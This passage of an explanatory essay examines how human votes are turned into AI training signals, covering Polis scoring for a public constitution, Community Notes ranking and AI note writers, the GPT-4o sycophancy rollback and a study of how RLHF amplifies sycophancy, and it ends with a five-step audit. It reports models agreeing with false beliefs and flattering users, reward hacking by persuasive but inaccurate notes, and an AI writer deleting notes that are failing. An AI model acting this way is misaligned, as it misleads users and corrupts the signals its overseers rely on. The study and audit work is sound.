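| 3 | 80% agree, 20% pass | 80% agree, 20% pass | 80% | 0.64 |

Only statement 1 gets in. Statement 2 has more support overall but too little in the smaller group, the kind of case the formula was designed for. Statement 3 fails although nobody disagrees with it, because a pass lowers the probability of agreement as much as a disagreement does. Both net score and approval ratio would put statement 3 first. The button combines "pass" with "unsure", so we can't tell from the votes whether the 20% who passed were indifferent, confused or opposed to the question.

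The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, so adding a fourth group would exclude it. Because the software forms the groups from votes on all the statements, changing votes on one statement can alter the result on another, which violates independence.

The cut-off came from Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles it used to train its Claude models. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Once selected, a statement that scored 0.96 had no more formal weight than one that barely passed, although the researchers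 mention weighting principles by score as an alternative.

The researchers used *Constitutional AI*, in which a model compares responses according to written principles and its judgements replace human votes on harmlessness. They trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness, so the public's votes influenced only part of the training.

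The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, and the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the text reports a barely significant lead of 22 Elo points (winning about 53% of comparisons) for the model with Anthropic's constitution, but the table labels the same score "harmfulness".

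The public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. So although a representative sample chose the constitution, the model's answers did not resemble the sample's opinions. Perhaps they shouldn't, since the participants had voted for impartiality.

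The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the model followed the 95 ideas people had voted for. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, still described adherence to specific principles as an open question.

A legal critique, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter than majority rule, since with two groups and a cut-off of 0.723, at least 72.3% of each group must agree. But it protects only minorities that the clustering detects. If 10% of each group objects to a statement, the statement can still score 0.81 and pass.

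### Notes that people with different views find helpful

Community Notes began in 2021 as Twitter's Birdwatch. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. According to X, a note becomes public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

The software converts "helpful" to 1, "somewhat helpful" to 0.5 and "not helpful" to 0. Missing ratings stay blank and the calculation skips them, so "somewhat helpful" counts as an opinion, not an abstention. But ratings are not missing at random. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that contributors mostly rate notes they come across while browsing, so an author's followers are more likely to rate notes on that author's posts.

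Their algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how lenient the rater is. f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The algorithm infers both viewpoints from voting patterns, without political labels. The *note intercept*, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what viewpoint and leniency explain.

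The algorithm picks the values that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large numbers. In the 2022 version, the penalty on μ and the intercepts was five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms, so the fit attributed support to shared viewpoint where possible. The system published notes with an intercept of 0.40 or more, labelled those at −0.08 or less "not helpful", and required more ratings for those in between.

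Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1, μ is 0.2, and all raters are equally lenient. Ignoring the penalties, three notes would score as follows:

| Note | Helpful, 80 raters | Helpful, 20 raters | Helpful overall | Note intercept | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Q | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| R | 100% | 50% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.50 |

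The intercept here is the average of the two sides' ratings, minus μ, so the side of 20 counts as much as the side of 80. P has more support than Q but stays unpublished. Q and R tie because the first side's enthusiasm for R offsets the second side's doubts. The Polis formula multiplies instead of averaging, and ranks Q above R. Both rules reward agreement across groups, but they differ in how much one side's support can compensate for weak support on the other.

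X has changed the details since. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note effectively needs 10 ratings before it can be published and 5 before it can be labelled "not helpful".

Wojcik and colleagues compared the algorithm with Birdwatch's original rule, which required at least 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful. In a survey, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the original rule, the reduction was 22%. But the researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey with new notes, the reduction for the algorithm's notes was 26%, although that survey also included notes slightly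 below the publication standard.

Published notes seem to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. Coverage is weaker. Among human-written notes with enough ratings for a verdict, only 10.4% were rated helpful, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of all notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) adds that ratings concentrate on a small share of notes, which means many others may never get enough ratings from sufficiently different people.

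Delay makes this worse. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, cite evidence that a note reduces reposts by about 50% if attached within 12 hours, but by less than 10% if attached after 48 hours.

### Who decides which notes appear

In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people. About 20% of raters cast 80% of the ratings, and the most active were also more politically polarised than the rest. When the researchers reran the official algorithm without some of these raters, it selected a different set of notes to publish. They conclude that publication often depends on a few dozen people. Some instability is unavoidable, because removing the most active raters also removes much of the data.

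Raters can also coordinate. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a published note "not helpful". The note lost its helpful status after about 24 hours. The timing doesn't prove the campaign caused the change, but the journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

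X tries to limit bad ratings by scoring the raters. Since September 2022, contributors have gained points when their ratings match a note's final status and lost points when they don't. They need enough points to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this rewards people for predicting the result instead of reporting their opinion. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between ratings and matching viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

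A falling correlation could also mean raters had become fairer. Twitter changed owners that October, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the points. Still, like weighting by estimated accuracy, the rule treats legitimate disagreement as poor work.

The proposed alternative first subtracts from each rating what the model predicts based on the rater's leniency and viewpoint, then gives more weight to raters whose remaining errors vary less. A rater whose remaining errors have a variance of 0.04 gets four times the weight of one with a variance of 0.16. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority can therefore keep full influence, as long as the disagreement is predictable. On Community Notes data, this method predicted unseen ratings better than the existing one.

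### Training note writers on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the ratings as a reward for AI note writers. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a new note, the software would compute a note intercept from the predicted ratings, and training would favour notes with high intercepts. Conitzer and colleagues had already proposed predicting individual judgments before aggregating them for RLHF in general.

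They also warn that a model trained this way might learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate, settle on one bland style that offends nobody, or produce more notes than people have time to rate. In their proposal, only humans rate the real notes and decide which ones appear.

X began allowing AI writers in September 2025, and part of the proposal is now in use. Miller and colleagues describe X's Community Writer, which uses two models, one of them further trained on what raters had found helpful. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. A year after X began allowing AI writers, the daily number of helpful notes was up 86%.

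AI notes did less well in a separate field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), where 13% reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes, though fewer AI notes were rated unhelpful (1.1% against 4.1%). The AI notes started later and collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises.

The Community Writer also deletes its own notes if early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but unpopular notes then disappear before they can be labelled "not helpful". Miller and colleagues count deletions as low-quality results, and any outside comparison of human and AI writers should do the same.

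### Thumbs as a reward

ChatGPT users face the simplest form of the three. They can give a response a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or nothing. OpenAI's two accounts of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o don't explain how training treated responses without a vote or how much weight the thumbs had. They do give a timeline:

- **24 and 25 April:** OpenAI released the update to users.
- **27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
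- **28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **29 April:** It published a first explanation.
- **2 May:** It published a longer one.

The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, the early assessment described at the start, was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal. The two are compatible if the thumbs signal gained influence as the main signal weakened. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

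OpenAI's tests before the release failed to catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

The user test was poor evidence because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The same kind of vote had helped train the model, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up votes would also do well on the test. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

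A different counting rule would probably not have helped. Many people judge the same item on Polis and Community Notes, but a ChatGPT response usually has one voter, who is also the person it flatters. If two users hold opposite beliefs and each approves an answer that agrees with them, the votes are unanimous, and every rule that respects unanimity rewards agreeing with the user. To detect the problem, the developer needs votes from people who didn't write the prompt.

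### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*) worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief, which a response either agrees with or corrects. In the idealised case, where training multiplies probabilities by e^(βr), they prove that agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of this factor is higher among agreeing responses than among corrections.

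Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting it. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time if β is 1 and 83% of the time if β is 3.

If β is small, only the average rewards matter. At higher values, a few responses with very high rewards can dominate. Suppose every correction earns 0, while 10% of agreeing responses earn 5 and the other 90% earn −1, for an average of −0.4. If agreement starts at 20%, it falls to 19.7% with β at 0.1 but rises to 79% with β at 1. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would wrongly conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

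The rewards come from raters' comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, whether agreement or correction earns more on average depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement, not on how many comparisons agreement wins. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an agreeing response to each of nine corrections, but only 1% prefer it to a tenth, very clear correction. A majority prefers agreement in nine of the ten comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections earn more on average.

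Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using many factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of responses to pick from. The same procedure made agreement rarer on the other questions.

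This supports the theory, but it doesn't show what happened to GPT-4o. The reward models were trained on comparisons, not thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers instructed the model to agree or correct, so its responses may differ from those it would give without that instruction. A conjecture they did not test is more relevant to ChatGPT. They suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, because raters favour responses that match their own mistakes.

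They also derive the smallest change to training that prevents amplification, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of each response that endorses a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of one point would bring agreement back to 20%. This method would not reduce agreement below the starting model's rate. It also requires software that reliably recognises both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model under strong optimisation might learn to exploit that software's errors.

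### An audit in five steps

A developer can audit any system of this kind with the following steps. Outsiders can do much of this for the first two systems, because Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and X publishes its ratings and code.

1. **Record reasons for abstention.** If the form does not ask for reasons, a random sample of abstainers can supply them. In the Polis project, separate buttons for "unsure" and "no preference" would have shown whether a pass deserved to count against a statement.

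2. **Recompute the result under three counting rules.** First reproduce the official result from the raw votes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) shows that this is feasible on a large scale: its authors ran X's own code on the entire public dataset to recalculate note intercepts. Then apply net score and approval ratio to the same votes, and list every item whose result changes. If the list is short, the choice of rule hardly matters. If it is long, somebody should defend the choice openly.

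3. **Vary the assumed reporting rates.** Divide an item's approvals by its rejections. If everyone has an opinion, the majority reverses only when approvers are more than that many times as likely to vote as rejecters. For B, with 12 approvals and 2 rejections, the figure is 6, so a moderate difference in reporting rates would not matter. Thumbs on a chatbot need this check most, because a large majority of silent users could hold almost any opinion.

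4. **Look for cycles.** Check every three leading items for a majority cycle, counting only raters who judged both items in a pair, and report how many there were. In the Polis project, if people had voted on statements at random, only about 19 of the 1,002 participants would have judged any given pair. A cycle among so few people may be an accident, so the developer should collect complete ballots on those three items before acting on it. With one voter per response, as in ChatGPT, this check is impossible without new votes.

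5. **Check unanimous items in the trained model.** Set aside some pairs of responses on which all raters agreed, keep them out of training, and count how often the reward model reverses them. If it reverses none of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%. At the rate that Nasipuri and colleagues found for a standard linear model, a developer would expect about seven reversals. Then test the final model as well. For a written constitution, this means taking the most widely supported principles and writing prompts that put each one under pressure. For thumbs, it means adding prompts that contain false beliefs and having people who did not write them judge the answers.
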